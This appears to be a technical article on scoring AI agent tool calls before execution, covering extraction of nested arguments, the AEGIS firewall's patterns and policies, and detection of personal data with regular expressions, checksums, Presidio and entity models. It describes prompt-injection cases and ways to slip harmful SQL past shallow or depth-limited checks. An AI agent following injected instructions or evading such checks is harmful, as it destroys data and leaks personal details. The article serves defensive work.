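# Scoring the risk of AI agent actions from their arguments: detecting personal data and destructive operations before execution

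## What a risk scorer sees when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as by searching files, querying databases, sending messages or running commands. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given argument values. Ordinary code around the model then runs the function. A pre-execution risk scorer reads the tool call before the function runs and rates the harm the call could do. Depending on the rating, the call runs, is blocked, or waits for a person to review it.

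*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. Some tools do both. A database query tool can read a table with one query and empty it with the next, so a scorer can't judge the risk of a call from the tool's name alone. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot development kit gives an example of control by name, a short list of forbidden tools that includes the shell. Such a rule blocks harmless shell commands along with dangerous ones, and a scorer can only tell them apart by reading the argument values.

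### The call as data

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the steps in a call. The developer gives the model a prompt and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a schema that declares the function's fields and their types (text, whole number, true or false, and so on). When the model calls a function, it returns the function's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The application decodes the arguments, runs the function and passes the result back to the model. Because the application always runs the function, it can check the call first. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, follows the same pattern.

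Two such calls, with invented values, look like this:

```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {
   "to": "dana@example.com",
   "body": "Maria Lopez (maria.lopez@example.com) moved her appointment to Friday."}}

{"name": "execute_sql",
 "arguments": {
   "query": "DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2020-01-01'"}}
```

OpenAI's guide includes a function send_email(to, body), and the protocol's specification includes an execute_sql tool whose query field takes a statement in SQL, the usual language of databases. An e-mail that contains personal data, meaning information that identifies a person, carries a risk of disclosure, and nobody can reliably recall it once it is sent. A query that deletes every order from before 2020 carries a risk of destruction, because the orders can't be recovered without a backup.

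Schemas differ in how tightly they limit a field. In OpenAI's weather example, the units field accepts only "celsius" and "fahrenheit", so a scorer has nothing to find there. The query field of execute_sql accepts any string. OpenAI recommends always enabling strict mode, which makes the model's arguments reliably follow the schema. But a query that empties a table fits the schema as well as one that counts its rows. Schema validation catches malformed calls but misses the risk in well-formed ones, which is mostly in their open text fields.

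The structure does show a scorer the role of each value. If the e-mail above were a single run of text, a search for e-mail addresses would find two, with no basis for treating them differently. With separate fields, Dana's address is in `to`, which must contain an address for the message to be sent, and Maria's is in `body`, as part of the content going to Dana. A scorer that expects an address in `to` and looks for others in `body` flags only messages that pass on somebody's details, whereas one that flags every address flags every e-mail. The recipient also affects the risk, since the same body is harmless if Dana works at the clinic's front desk and may be a breach if she does not.

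This advantage has limits. The tool's developer chooses the field names, and a field called `data` reveals almost nothing about its role. OpenAI also supports custom tools that take free text and have no fields. Tools in the Model Context Protocol may include annotations that describe their behaviour, but the protocol requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a scorer should not lower its rating because a tool's own annotations make it sound safe. The JSON also doesn't describe the structure inside a string, such as the grammar of the statement in `query`.

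### Between the model's output and execution

A scorer can intercept the execute_sql call at several points between the model and the database. The earliest is the software library that the application uses to call the model. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) patches that library at run time, without changes to the agent's code, so that it suspends each tool call until a separate gateway has evaluated it. The patch covers only traffic through the library, so a program that calls the database directly bypasses the check.

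A hook is a point where an agent lets developers run their own code. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the PreToolUse hook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs after the model writes a tool's arguments and before the tool processes them. The developer's script receives the tool's name and input, the working directory, the permission mode and the location of the conversation transcript, and can print a decision. If it prints nothing, the call still has to pass the normal permission rules.

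Further along, a proxy can stand between the agent and the tool server. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts its enforcement point there and sends every proposed action through it. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes some of this work easier by putting the tool's name in an HTTP header and letting a server have chosen arguments copied into headers as well (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification's own execute_sql example, though, the copied argument is the region in which the query runs, so a risk scorer still has to read the body of the request to see the query itself. Copying more arguments into headers is a poor remedy, because every intermediary on the route could read them, and the Model Context Protocol advises against it for passwords, keys and personal data.

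A risk check can also run later, after the tool has started. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and evaluates each one before the kernel executes it. A denied operation never takes effect, and the harmless parts of the same tool run can go ahead. A system call has no field named `to` or `body`, so the language model that judges it also receives the user's task and the context of the tool call.

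In Claude Code, a hook that checks tool calls does not block a call by default if the hook crashes, runs past its time limit, or has no script at the configured path. Developers who want these failures to block the call have to configure the hook that way. Any figure for how many harmful calls a scorer catches therefore holds only if the scorer is running and the system waits for its answer.

A log written after an action cannot prevent it, even if the log is complete and accurate. By the time the entry exists, the e-mail is in Dana's inbox. For the query, the entry may contain the text of the DELETE statement but not the rows it removed, so they cannot be restored from the entry. Similarly, according to Anthropic's reference, a hook that watches files for changes runs after the change and cannot block the write. Logs are still useful to someone investigating a leak, who needs to know which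 addresses went where. Model Context Protocol recommends that client software log tool usage for audit and, in the same list, that it show the arguments to the user before the call goes out.

### Mistakes and planted instructions

An agent can make a harmful call without anyone intending harm. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, on 580 scenarios in areas such as e-mail, calendars and customer service, and classified their failures. Some agents picked the wrong tool or filled a field with a wrong value. Others took steps in the wrong order, such as cancelling an order before checking that it was eligible. Among the stronger models, 52–57% of failures came from omitting a call that the task required. An omitted call has no arguments for a scorer to read, and if that call was a check, the call that follows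 may look ordinary.

The other cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that the model processes. Kim and colleagues distinguish indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves, from direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the input that the agent receives from its user. For example, an agent summarising customer reviews might find an instruction to mail out the customer list and follow it. The survey separately lists planting false data, which requires no instructions. An attacker could put a wrong account number on an invoice, and the agent would copy it into a payment.

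A scorer that reads argument values may receive the same DELETE statement in all of these cases, and also when the user asked for exactly that deletion. This makes detection easier, since a statement destroys the same rows however it came about, but it makes it harder to judge whether the statement should run. The arguments alone do not show whether the instruction came from the principal (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts) or from content that the agent retrieved, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has the policy engine receive a record of the instruction's source along with the action.

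### Allow, block or hold

The usual decisions are to allow the call, to block it or to hold it for review. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, writes the choice as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the state of the running agent and P for the policy in force. Scoring by argument values mainly uses A, along with some information from T. A system that decides on such a score alone ignores Σ, so it gives identical calls the same answer at any point in a task.

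*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that suspends the agent until a higher authority responds, which may be a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) includes a prompt that gives reviewing models grounds for asking a person: the action may be reasonable, but it lacks a safety-critical parameter, its authority is relayed or unclear, its effect is irreversible and large, or it reaches protected material in bulk. Argument values can reveal several of these. For example, the text of a DELETE statement with no condition shows that the deletion affects the whole table and is hard to undo, but it doesn't show who authorised it.

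Some systems offer more than three outcomes. Claude Code has a fourth, defer, which ends the agent's turn so that the call can resume later. It also lets a hook rewrite the arguments before the tool runs, so a scorer could remove Maria's address from the e-mail and let the rest through. When several hooks disagree, deny takes precedence, followed by defer, ask and allow. The guardrails that Naik and colleagues built can return a call to the agent with a note on what is wrong, such as a missing user ID. If the agent uses up its retries, they block the call and alert a person. These guardrails recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Most of the team works at Vectara, whose framework is one of the three in the benchmark, though they built the guardrails in another, LlamaIndex. The guardrails also read the agent's current plan, so the result is weak evidence about how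 well a scorer could do with argument values alone.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Holding uncertain calls for review takes up people's time, and reviewers who see mostly harmless calls may start approving them unread. Judging a scorer therefore takes more than one number. For example, suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls in a day, 100 of them harmful, and a call counts as flagged if the scorer blocks or holds it.

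| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful calls that the scorer flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Both figures look good. Precision, the share of flagged calls that are harmful, is 90 of 288, or 31%, so a reviewer who works through the flags meets more than two false alarms for every real one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

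F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.46

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless calls, the same scorer, with the same recall and false-positive rate, flags 4,500 of the harmful calls and 100 of the harmless ones. Its precision rises to 98% and its F1 to 0.94. A benchmark that is half attacks therefore overstates the precision and F1 of a scorer whose real traffic is almost all harmless, and the false-positive rate is a better guide to how often the scorer would interrupt ordinary work. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, although false alarms and misses are seldom equally harmful. A reviewer might clear a false alarm on a DELETE statement in a minute, while a harmful statement that the scorer misses could erase years of the company's order records.

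## How argument values are extracted and matched against patterns

Argument values can be scored with the least computation by searching their text for patterns, which are regular expressions (formulas that describe sets of strings) or keywords typical of harmful calls. AEGIS, the open-source firewall that Yuan and colleagues described in March 2026, mainly uses this method. After its patch suspends a tool call, the AEGIS gateway extracts the text from the arguments, matches it against 22 patterns and checks the call against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

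The following call, again invented, shows why the gateway needs these steps:

```json
{"name": "sync_report",
 "arguments": {
   "target": "monthly",
   "options": {
     "retries": 3,
     "before": [
       {"label": "tidy",
        "statement": "SELECT 1; DROP TABLE orders"}]}}}
```

The call contains a command to delete the whole orders table, in the second half of an SQL string nested several levels deeper than the `target` field. Both the tool's name and the `target` field suggest a harmless copy.

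### Extracting strings from nested fields

AEGIS searches the arguments recursively. It adds each string to a list, and when it reaches an object or an array, it does the same with everything inside. From this call it collects "monthly", "tidy" and the SQL text, while a check that reads only the top level finds just "monthly". Developers often nest fields for ordinary reasons, such as sending several operations in one call, but an attacker can also use nesting to hide a harmful value from a shallow check.

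The recursion needs a limit because a call with enormous arguments could tie up the gateway while the agent waits. AEGIS stops at depth 32 or after 10,000 strings, and if it stops early it flags the call as suspicious. Without that flag, an attacker could get any value past the patterns by placing it beyond the limit. In tests, the extractor recovered harmful values at depths 9 and 20. It could not reach a value at depth 50, so it flagged the call. Large but harmless calls can trigger the same flag. For example, an upload of a spreadsheet with 2,000 rows and six columns of text exceeds the limit because it contains 12,000 strings.

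AEGIS extracts only strings, so the list doesn't include the 3 in `retries`. That number hardly matters, but in another tool a number could be the amount of a payment, and a true-or-false field could decide whether a deletion includes subfolders. The list also has no field names, so the pattern stage can't distinguish a recipient from the content of a message. One of the paper's sample calls is an e-mail with a Social Security number and a card number in its body. AEGIS reports both numbers and the recipient's own address as personal data.

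### What the patterns look for

The 22 patterns fall into seven categories:

| Category | Patterns | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7 | Signs of tampering with a query, such as an added condition, a deliberate delay or a second statement |
| Path traversal | 4 | File paths that climb out of the permitted folder, written plainly or in encoded form |
| Shell injection | 4 | Characters that attach a further command, and downloads from a web address |
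| Prompt injection | 3 | Phrases that tell a model to drop its instructions |
| Sensitive files | 2 | 14 locations that typically hold passwords, keys or settings |
| Data exfiltration | 1 | More than 5 KB of content sent to an external address |
| Leakage of personal data | 1 | 11 types of identifier and credential |

The total of 22 depends on what counts as one pattern, since the three prompt-injection patterns contain 17 smaller ones and the single pattern for personal data covers 11 types. Path traversal needs four patterns, partly because a path can be written in several encodings and each encoding needs its own pattern.

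In the invented call, the SQL text matches the pattern for a second statement. The DELETE query in the first section, which removes the orders from before 2020, is a single statement with no sign of tampering, so it matches none of the SQL techniques that the paper lists. AEGIS can still stop the query with a policy, and the paper's example policy forbids all statements that write to a database. Yuan's *I built an open-source firewall for AI agents* includes DELETE among the things that AEGIS catches by default, so a built-in policy or an unlisted pattern presumably covers it. Most of the listed patterns describe how attackers write, and an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to write that way.

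Patterns also match text that won't be executed. In another of the paper's samples, AEGIS blocks a web search because the query contains jailbreak phrases, which are meant to get a model to break its rules. A security researcher reading about such attacks would type much the same query, and the search engine wouldn't follow the phrases as instructions, though they may well be a sign that something has gone wrong with the agent.

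When a field takes values from a small, stable set, a scorer can look for known good values instead of signs of harm. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a list of tool, argument and value combinations from earlier harmless runs, and checks it when its other rules leave a call ambiguous. The list covers recipients, accounts, credentials, file references and product identifiers, but not message bodies or web addresses, because these change with every call. For the e-mail to Dana, such a list could confirm that the agent has written to her before, but it couldn't help with the text about Maria. A scorer therefore most needs patterns, or a language model that reads the text, when it checks free text.

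### Why content ranks above the tool's name

AEGIS also classifies each call by type, because the type determines which policies apply. It gives the most weight to the content of the arguments, less to keywords in the tool's name, and the least to the operator's settings on the server. If the name came first, `sync_report` might be classified as a reporting tool, and a database policy would not apply to it.

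Tool names and descriptions are unreliable fairly often. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They counted the name and input schema as part of the description, since an agent relies on all of these when it picks a tool. About 10% of the tools had a mismatch, and 35% of the 2,214 servers offered at least one such tool. One tool was described as executing SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but its code ran any SQL it received and made the changes permanent. The counts are estimates from an automated checker that uses a language model, though 96% of its alarms were correct on a test set of real tools. Many of the mismatches can arise without an attacker, because a developer can change the code and forget to update the description.

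A scorer can rely on a server's own annotations only if the server is trusted. By default, Model Context Protocol (2026) treats a tool with no annotations as potentially destructive. A scorer that follows this default gives every unannotated tool the same rating, so it needs the arguments to tell one call from another.

Ranking content first can cause errors when the content is about something other than the action. If a support agent e-mails a customer an explanation of a database error and quotes the faulty SQL, the SQL may match a pattern and lead AEGIS to classify the e-mail as a database call. AEGIS could avoid some of these errors by recording which field each string came from, since the `body` field of an e-mail tool seldom contains anything that a database will run.

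### Policies and the decision

A policy in AEGIS is a JSON Schema, the same kind of description that developers use to declare a tool's fields. The gateway prepares each schema once and keeps it in memory, so repeated checks are fast. The policy check receives the original arguments rather than the extracted list, and it can therefore test numbers, true-or-false values and the contents of a particular field. A clinic that wants its agent to write only to its own staff might use this schema:

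```json
{"properties": {"to": {"pattern": "@example\\.com$"}}}
```

The schema accepts an e-mail to dana@example.com and rejects one to another domain. It also accepts some calls that the clinic would want to stop. If the tool names its field `recipient`, the rule for `to` is never applied, because JSON Schema allows a field to be absent unless the schema lists it as required. If `to` holds an array of addresses, the call also passes, because a text pattern in JSON Schema applies only to strings. To close both gaps, the clinic would have to declare the field as required and its type as string for each tool that sends mail. AEGIS can have a language model draft a schema from a plain description of the policy, but a draft with either gap would look correct to most readers.

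In the code that Yuan and colleagues print, the gateway blocks any call that violates a policy, holds other calls for review if the patterns rate them high or critical, and allows the rest. In the paper's sample responses, however, it holds calls rated high but blocks those rated critical, such as an attempt to read a private key. Policies may also have forbidden those calls, or the working version may be stricter than the simplified code. If the gateway blocks a call instead of holding it, a false match stops a legitimate action rather than only taking up a reviewer's time.

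*SkillGate* (2026) uses pattern matches only to select files for a language model, which makes the decision. It scans skill files, which contain instructions for coding agents, with 530 patterns, mostly derived from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. *SkillGate* attributes this design to the high false-positive rates of pure pattern matching. Skill files aren't tool calls, but the same design would suit a gateway whose patterns take little compute and are imprecise, provided the agent can wait for the model's answer.

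### What the tests of AEGIS support

Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks they tested. It raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds.

A perfect score on 48 attacks is compatible with a fair number of misses. Suppose that AEGIS misses a share m of all attacks like these, and that the 48 are independent draws. The probability that it catches every one is (1 − m)^48. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

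m = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

AEGIS could miss about 6% of such attacks and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. To bring this bound on the miss rate down to 1%, it would have to catch about 300 attacks in a row. The bound is much looser for each of the suite's seven categories. If a category has about seven attacks, catching all of them is compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the suite, which is a bigger problem than the suite's size. Yuan and colleagues curated the attacks from earlier benchmarks and from techniques documented by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Someone writing patterns would naturally start from the same techniques. Success on the suite therefore shows that the patterns work as intended on known attacks, and Yuan and colleagues concede that AEGIS may miss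 new variants. Testing more attacks of the same kind would not show how well AEGIS works against attackers who are free to rephrase.

A fixed list of patterns did much worse on a different test in *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on another runtime checker. The paper's baseline, 50 hand-written patterns for well-known dangerous operations, gave the right verdict on 49.3% of 300 scenarios. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model given no worked examples, was right 82.3% of the time, but it took 1,345 milliseconds per call including the network, against 0.05 for the patterns. The verdicts include warnings and reviews as well as allowing and blocking, so a wrong verdict isn't necessarily a missed attack. The paper also uses the list as a lower bound, so there was little reason to make it good. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a few dozen patterns will do as well on other people's scenarios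 as AEGIS did on its own suite.

The false-positive rate rests on more data than the catch rate, but it is also uncertain. Six false alarms in 500 calls give a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.6%. All six were legitimate SQL queries that used OR to combine conditions, as in a search for customers in one region or another, and the OR matched the pattern for injection. The rate would probably be lower for an agent that never queries a database and higher for one that does little else. The harmless calls included SQL queries, file reads, requests to other services and text processing. If these were equally common, the six false alarms came from 125 queries, a rate of 4.8%. Yuan and colleagues suggest a setting for the affected tool that would keep the rule in force elsewhere, but that tool is the one that queries the database, where a real injection would do its damage.

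The kinds of harmless call the paper names are also mostly read operations. The hardest cases for a scorer are legitimate calls that look dangerous, such as a deletion the user asked for or an e-mail that has to contain a patient's details. A test with few such calls provides little evidence of how often AEGIS would interrupt an agent whose job is to clean up databases or write to patients.

Catch rates and false alarms also depend on how strict the operator makes the system, and AEGIS has results for only one setting. *Parallax* (2026) gives results for two. The system's default setting blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate calls (36%). The three attacks that the default setting missed were ambiguous actions, including deleting a temporary file and sending a message to a plausible-looking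 web address. Here too, the system's builders wrote the test suite, and testing on it exposed gaps in the rules, such as credential files that no rule protected.

The delay is the least doubtful of the three results. Language models commonly take 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so an extra 8.3 milliseconds is barely noticeable. The gateway ran locally, however, and a remote one would add network time. The figure applies to calls that AEGIS decides by itself. When AEGIS holds a call for review, the agent checks for the reviewer's answer every two seconds for up to five minutes and does nothing else while it waits.

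### Returning a call for correction

When AEGIS blocks a call, the agent can tell the user that the request was rejected, but often the task was fine and only one argument was wrong. Naik and colleagues built guardrails that can return such a call to the agent with a note. The guardrails run three checks at the same time before each step. The first tests whether the arguments fit the tool's schema and make sense in context, the second looks for required calls that the agent has skipped, and the third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. The agent gets at most two retries.

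Naik and colleagues call these guardrails rule-based, but all three use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to apply the rules. Unlike the patterns in AEGIS, they therefore require running a model at every step.

The published recovery rate comes from one agent, Claude Opus 4.5. It failed 151 of the 580 scenarios without guardrails. With guardrails, it passed 30 of those but failed two that it had previously passed, so its overall pass rate rose from 74% to 79%. Agents vary from run to run, and some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. But if chance played a large part, more than two of the earlier passes should have turned into failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the results, which may favour guardrails that run on the same model. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

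These results don't separate the value of the explanation from the value of catching the error. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation directly. The system checks each call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs. In one condition the agent learned only that its call had not run, and in the other it also received the broken rule and a hint. Agents recovered 48 actions after a denial with the explanation, compared with 34 without it. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each model ran each task once per condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

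LeanGuard can also search for a corrected argument without querying the model. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend 70 more, the search can return 40, as long as the task allows a smaller amount. In a replay of recorded denials, it found a permitted correction for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of their argument values, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The live system doesn't yet use this search.

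*ToolSafe* (2026) found a similar advantage for feedback when agents faced attacks. Guardrails that stopped the agent on detection improved safety but caused it to fail some legitimate tasks, whereas feedback improved both safety and the completion of legitimate tasks. The prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent either refuse the task or propose a new call, which the guardrail also checks.

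That second check is essential, but it may not be enough when it relies on patterns. If an attacker's instructions are still in the agent's context, the agent can use a message that names the matching pattern to work out what to reword, and the same pattern may then miss the new version. LeanGuard is less exposed to this because many of its rules concern facts outside the call. If a rule requires the customer's confirmation, the system looks for it in its own records, so rewording the arguments cannot satisfy the rule.

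## Detecting personal data in argument fields

Some personal data, such as a card number, has a fixed format, but other data, such as a hospital's name that reveals a diagnosis, does not. In the e-mail to Dana, a pattern can find Maria's address in the `body` field, but recognising "Maria Lopez" as a person's name requires a list of names or a model trained on language. Scorers therefore combine several kinds of detector, from regular expressions to language models.

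### Format patterns

Yuan and colleagues print six of the patterns that AEGIS uses to find identifiers and credentials. Three of them concern people:

```
E-mail address          \b[\w.+-]+@[\w.-]+\.\w{2,}\b
Social Security number  \b(?!000|9\d{2})\d{3}-(?!00)\d{2}-(?!0000)\d{4}\b
Card number             \b(?:\d[ -]?){13,16}\b
```

In this notation, `\d` stands for a digit, `\w` for a letter, digit or underscore, and `\b` for the edge of a word. Braces give the number of repetitions, and `(?!...)` means that the enclosed pattern must not come next.

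Nearly everything the e-mail pattern matches is an address, but the pattern fires on every call to a mail tool because every e-mail has a recipient. AEGIS held its sample e-mail with the Social Security and card numbers for review, although the paper's caption describes the call as allowed. The sample doesn't show whether the recipient's address alone would have been enough to hold the call. If so, the agent couldn't send any e-mail without review. AEGIS raised no such false alarm on its 500 harmless calls, but the paper doesn't list e-mail among their types. A scorer that keeps the field names can avoid the problem by ignoring addresses in `to`.

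The Social Security pattern excludes some numbers that can't be valid, such as those that begin with 000 or 9. It also requires hyphens, so it misses a number typed with spaces or as nine digits in a row. Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)* describes a detector that looks for all three forms. AEGIS could drop the hyphens too, but the remaining rules exclude very little. A random nine-digit number satisfies them with a probability of

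0.899 × 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.89

where the three factors are the shares of permitted values for the first three digits, the next two and the last four. For example, a demonstration on Hugging Face of Presidio, an open-source toolkit for detecting personal data, includes the passport number 191280342. Without the hyphens, the pattern would report it as a Social Security number.

The card pattern accepts any run of 13 to 16 digits, with or without spaces and hyphens. It therefore also matches current times recorded in milliseconds since the start of 1970, a common format, because they have 13 digits. For example, an SQL query for orders placed since 1767225600000, which is midnight UTC on 1 January 2026, would appear to contain a card number. The pattern also misses some real cards. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, card numbers have between 12 and 19 digits, but the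 AEGIS pattern finds nothing in an unbroken run of 17 or more. It can't find a card number sent as a JSON number either, because AEGIS extracts only strings.

### Checksums

The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which lets software catch most typing errors. To test a number with the Luhn formula, start from the right and double every second digit, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. The number is valid if the digits then add up to a multiple of 10. The Presidio demonstration includes the sample card number 4095-2609-9393-4932:

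```
Digits           4 0 9 5    2 6 0 9    9 3 9 3    4 9 3 2
After doubling   8 0 9 5    4 6 0 9    9 3 9 3    8 9 6 2
Group totals        22         19         24         25
```

The total is 90, so the number passes. If only the last digit changed, the total could be anything from 88 to 97, and 90 is the only multiple of 10 in that range. Whatever the earlier digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes a number pass, so a random run of digits has a one in ten chance of passing.

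The timestamp 1767225600000 has a checksum total of 31 and fails. The timestamp nine milliseconds later ends in 9, has a total of 40 and passes. If an agent's queries contain 1,000 timestamps a day, a card pattern without a checksum would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, and the checksum would reduce them to about 100. The checksum takes almost no computing time and doesn't reduce recall, because every correctly typed card number passes. The AEGIS code that Yuan and colleagues print applies no checksum to its card pattern. Presidio applies one, and so does the detector described in Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for*. The Microsoft detector accepts only 16-digit numbers.

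A checksum helps only if the issuer built one into the number. Social Security numbers, phone numbers and dates of birth have none. When they also lack a distinctive format, a detector has to use the surrounding text to recognise them.

### Context words and confidence scores

A nine-digit number is more likely to be a Social Security number if the words "social security" appear beside it. Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server* describes a detector that uses such clues to identify Australian medical account numbers. If a number passes the checksum, the detector gives it a confidence of 95 when a keyword appears within 300 characters and 85 otherwise. The keywords include "medicare", "mortgage account" and "credit card loan", so the wording of an ordinary bank letter could also raise the score.

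Presidio combines many detectors with a check of the words around each match. Its developers work at Microsoft, but it isn't an official Microsoft product. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the toolkit has a registry of recognisers, each looking for one or more types of personal data. A recogniser can use regular expressions, a machine-learning model or both, and developers can add validation logic to its patterns. Each match has a type, a start and end position, and a confidence score. Another component then looks for context words near the match and adjusts the score. By default it compares the dictionary forms of words, so "cards" counts as "card", but it doesn't support context phrases of more than one word.

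The developer of a pattern chooses its starting score. In an example from Microsoft, a pattern for any run of digits has a score of 0.5, so it matches the house number in "I live in 510 Broad st." with that confidence. Tessl, a software company, publishes a copy of Presidio's settings in which a context word adds 0.35 to the score and raises it to at least 0.4, so a match that starts at 0.5 would reach 0.85.

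The score is therefore not the probability that a match is correct, and no threshold is right for every application. Microsoft says Presidio's default threshold is 0, so it returns every match. deepset, whose Haystack framework includes Presidio, sets the threshold at 0.35. Equalify, whose software checks university course materials, uses 0.85. At that threshold, a pattern that starts at 0.5 would count only when a context word appears nearby. Microsoft advises developers to test each recogniser on representative data before adding it. For a risk scorer, representative data means real argument values, including the timestamps, order numbers and database queries that the agent normally sends.

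In a tool call, the field name is often the best context for interpreting a value. A detector that receives only the value from `{"ssn": "123456789"}` has no context to identify the nine digits as a social security number. A scorer can supply that context by adding the field name to the text before analysing it. Context can also cause false positives. If an agent writes to a customer, "Never send us your social security number. Your order number is 191280342", a context rule may raise the order number's score because "social security number" appears nearby.

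### Named-entity models

A named-entity model learns to find the names of people, organisations and places by training on text in which annotators have marked them. It uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise a name that was not in its training text. Presidio can run such models from several sources, including the language-processing library spaCy.

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a system that looks for ten categories of private data in tool calls and rewrites the values that a tool doesn't need. Using regular expressions alone, the system had a recall of 0.435 for direct identifiers, a category that includes Social Security numbers, e-mail addresses and phone numbers. Adding a small spaCy entity model raised recall to 0.739, so the system still missed about one direct identifier in four. The model also added 26 milliseconds to the median delay, which was otherwise under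 2 milliseconds. Since entity models are mainly good at finding names, many of the identifiers that the regular expressions missed were probably names.

Li and Xu also wrote and labelled the test scenarios. As a check, they had GPT-4o and Claude label 35 of the calls independently. The models marked 5.3 and 7.6 private items per call, compared with 3.4 in the original labels. Recall counts only the items in the original labels, so the published figures leave out any private items that only the models marked.

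On the 73 calls in the main part of the benchmark, Li and Xu compared their system with commonly used tools:

| Detector | Items found per call |
|---|---|
| ToolMinimize with spaCy | 8.56 |
| ToolMinimize, regular expressions only | 6.30 |
| Presidio | 4.70 |
| Google Cloud DLP | 4.42 |
| AWS Comprehend | 3.30 |

This comparison favours ToolMinimize because its ten categories include habits, intentions and family relations, which general-purpose detectors aren't built to find. The counts also include any false detections. ToolMinimize's detector flagged four of 20 harmless scenarios, a false-positive rate of 20% (95% interval about 6% to 44%).

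Entity models also cause false alarms. Equalify turned off Presidio's detectors for people, dates and locations because they often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for personal data. Tool arguments are full of such terms, and many are fragments, which give a model less context than the text it was trained on. An entity model's false alarms may outweigh its benefits for an agent that handles mostly code, but without one, most names go undetected when an agent writes to patients.

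Without a time limit, ToolMinimize also took 10.8 seconds or longer on one call in a hundred, mainly because of long, deeply nested arguments, so Li and Xu cap classification at two seconds. A scorer with such a cap needs a rule for calls it has not finished scanning. AEGIS has a similar rule for calls that exceed its limits on nesting depth and number of strings.

### Rules, classifiers and model judges compared

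In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on the same set of reasoning traces, the steps a language model writes on the way to an answer. They did not test tool arguments. The team put 11 types of synthetic personal data into prompts, asked six language models to recall it step by step, and measured how often each detector detected the data when it reappeared.

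| Detector | Mean recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | 0.414 | 0.632 |
| Linear classifier | 0.321 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2, an entity model | 0.560 | 0.841 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.492 | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.848 | 0.741 |

The risk-weighted F1 gives card and Social Security numbers nine times the weight of names, sex, job titles and company names. Dates of birth and contact details have weights in between. A detector with high recall can therefore have a lower risk-weighted F1 if it misses the most sensitive numbers.

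The rules found every e-mail address and card number but no names, job titles, company names or mentions of a person's sex. Missing these four of the 11 types entirely limited their mean recall to at most 7/11, or 0.64. They also found only 26–38% of Social Security numbers, probably because the rule relied on hyphens and many numbers in the synthetic data had none. If so, the low recall is a measured example of the weakness in the AEGIS pattern.

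The linear classifier, a logistic regression on words and word pairs, did worse than the rules. It learns which words tend to appear in texts with personal data. This worked for sex, where the same few words recur, and the classifier caught at least 93% of cases. It found at most 5% of names and 9% of card numbers, because a new name or card number is a word that was not in its training data.

GLiNER2 takes descriptions of the entities to look for, such as "full name", so developers can use it without further training. Its results are hard to interpret because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. In the summary, its mean recall is 0.560, and its recall is below 0.50 for five of the six models. In the detailed results by data type, its averages for the same six models are between 0.90 and 0.99, which would make its mean about 0.96 and put it ahead of Claude Opus. The order of the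 two best detectors is therefore uncertain.

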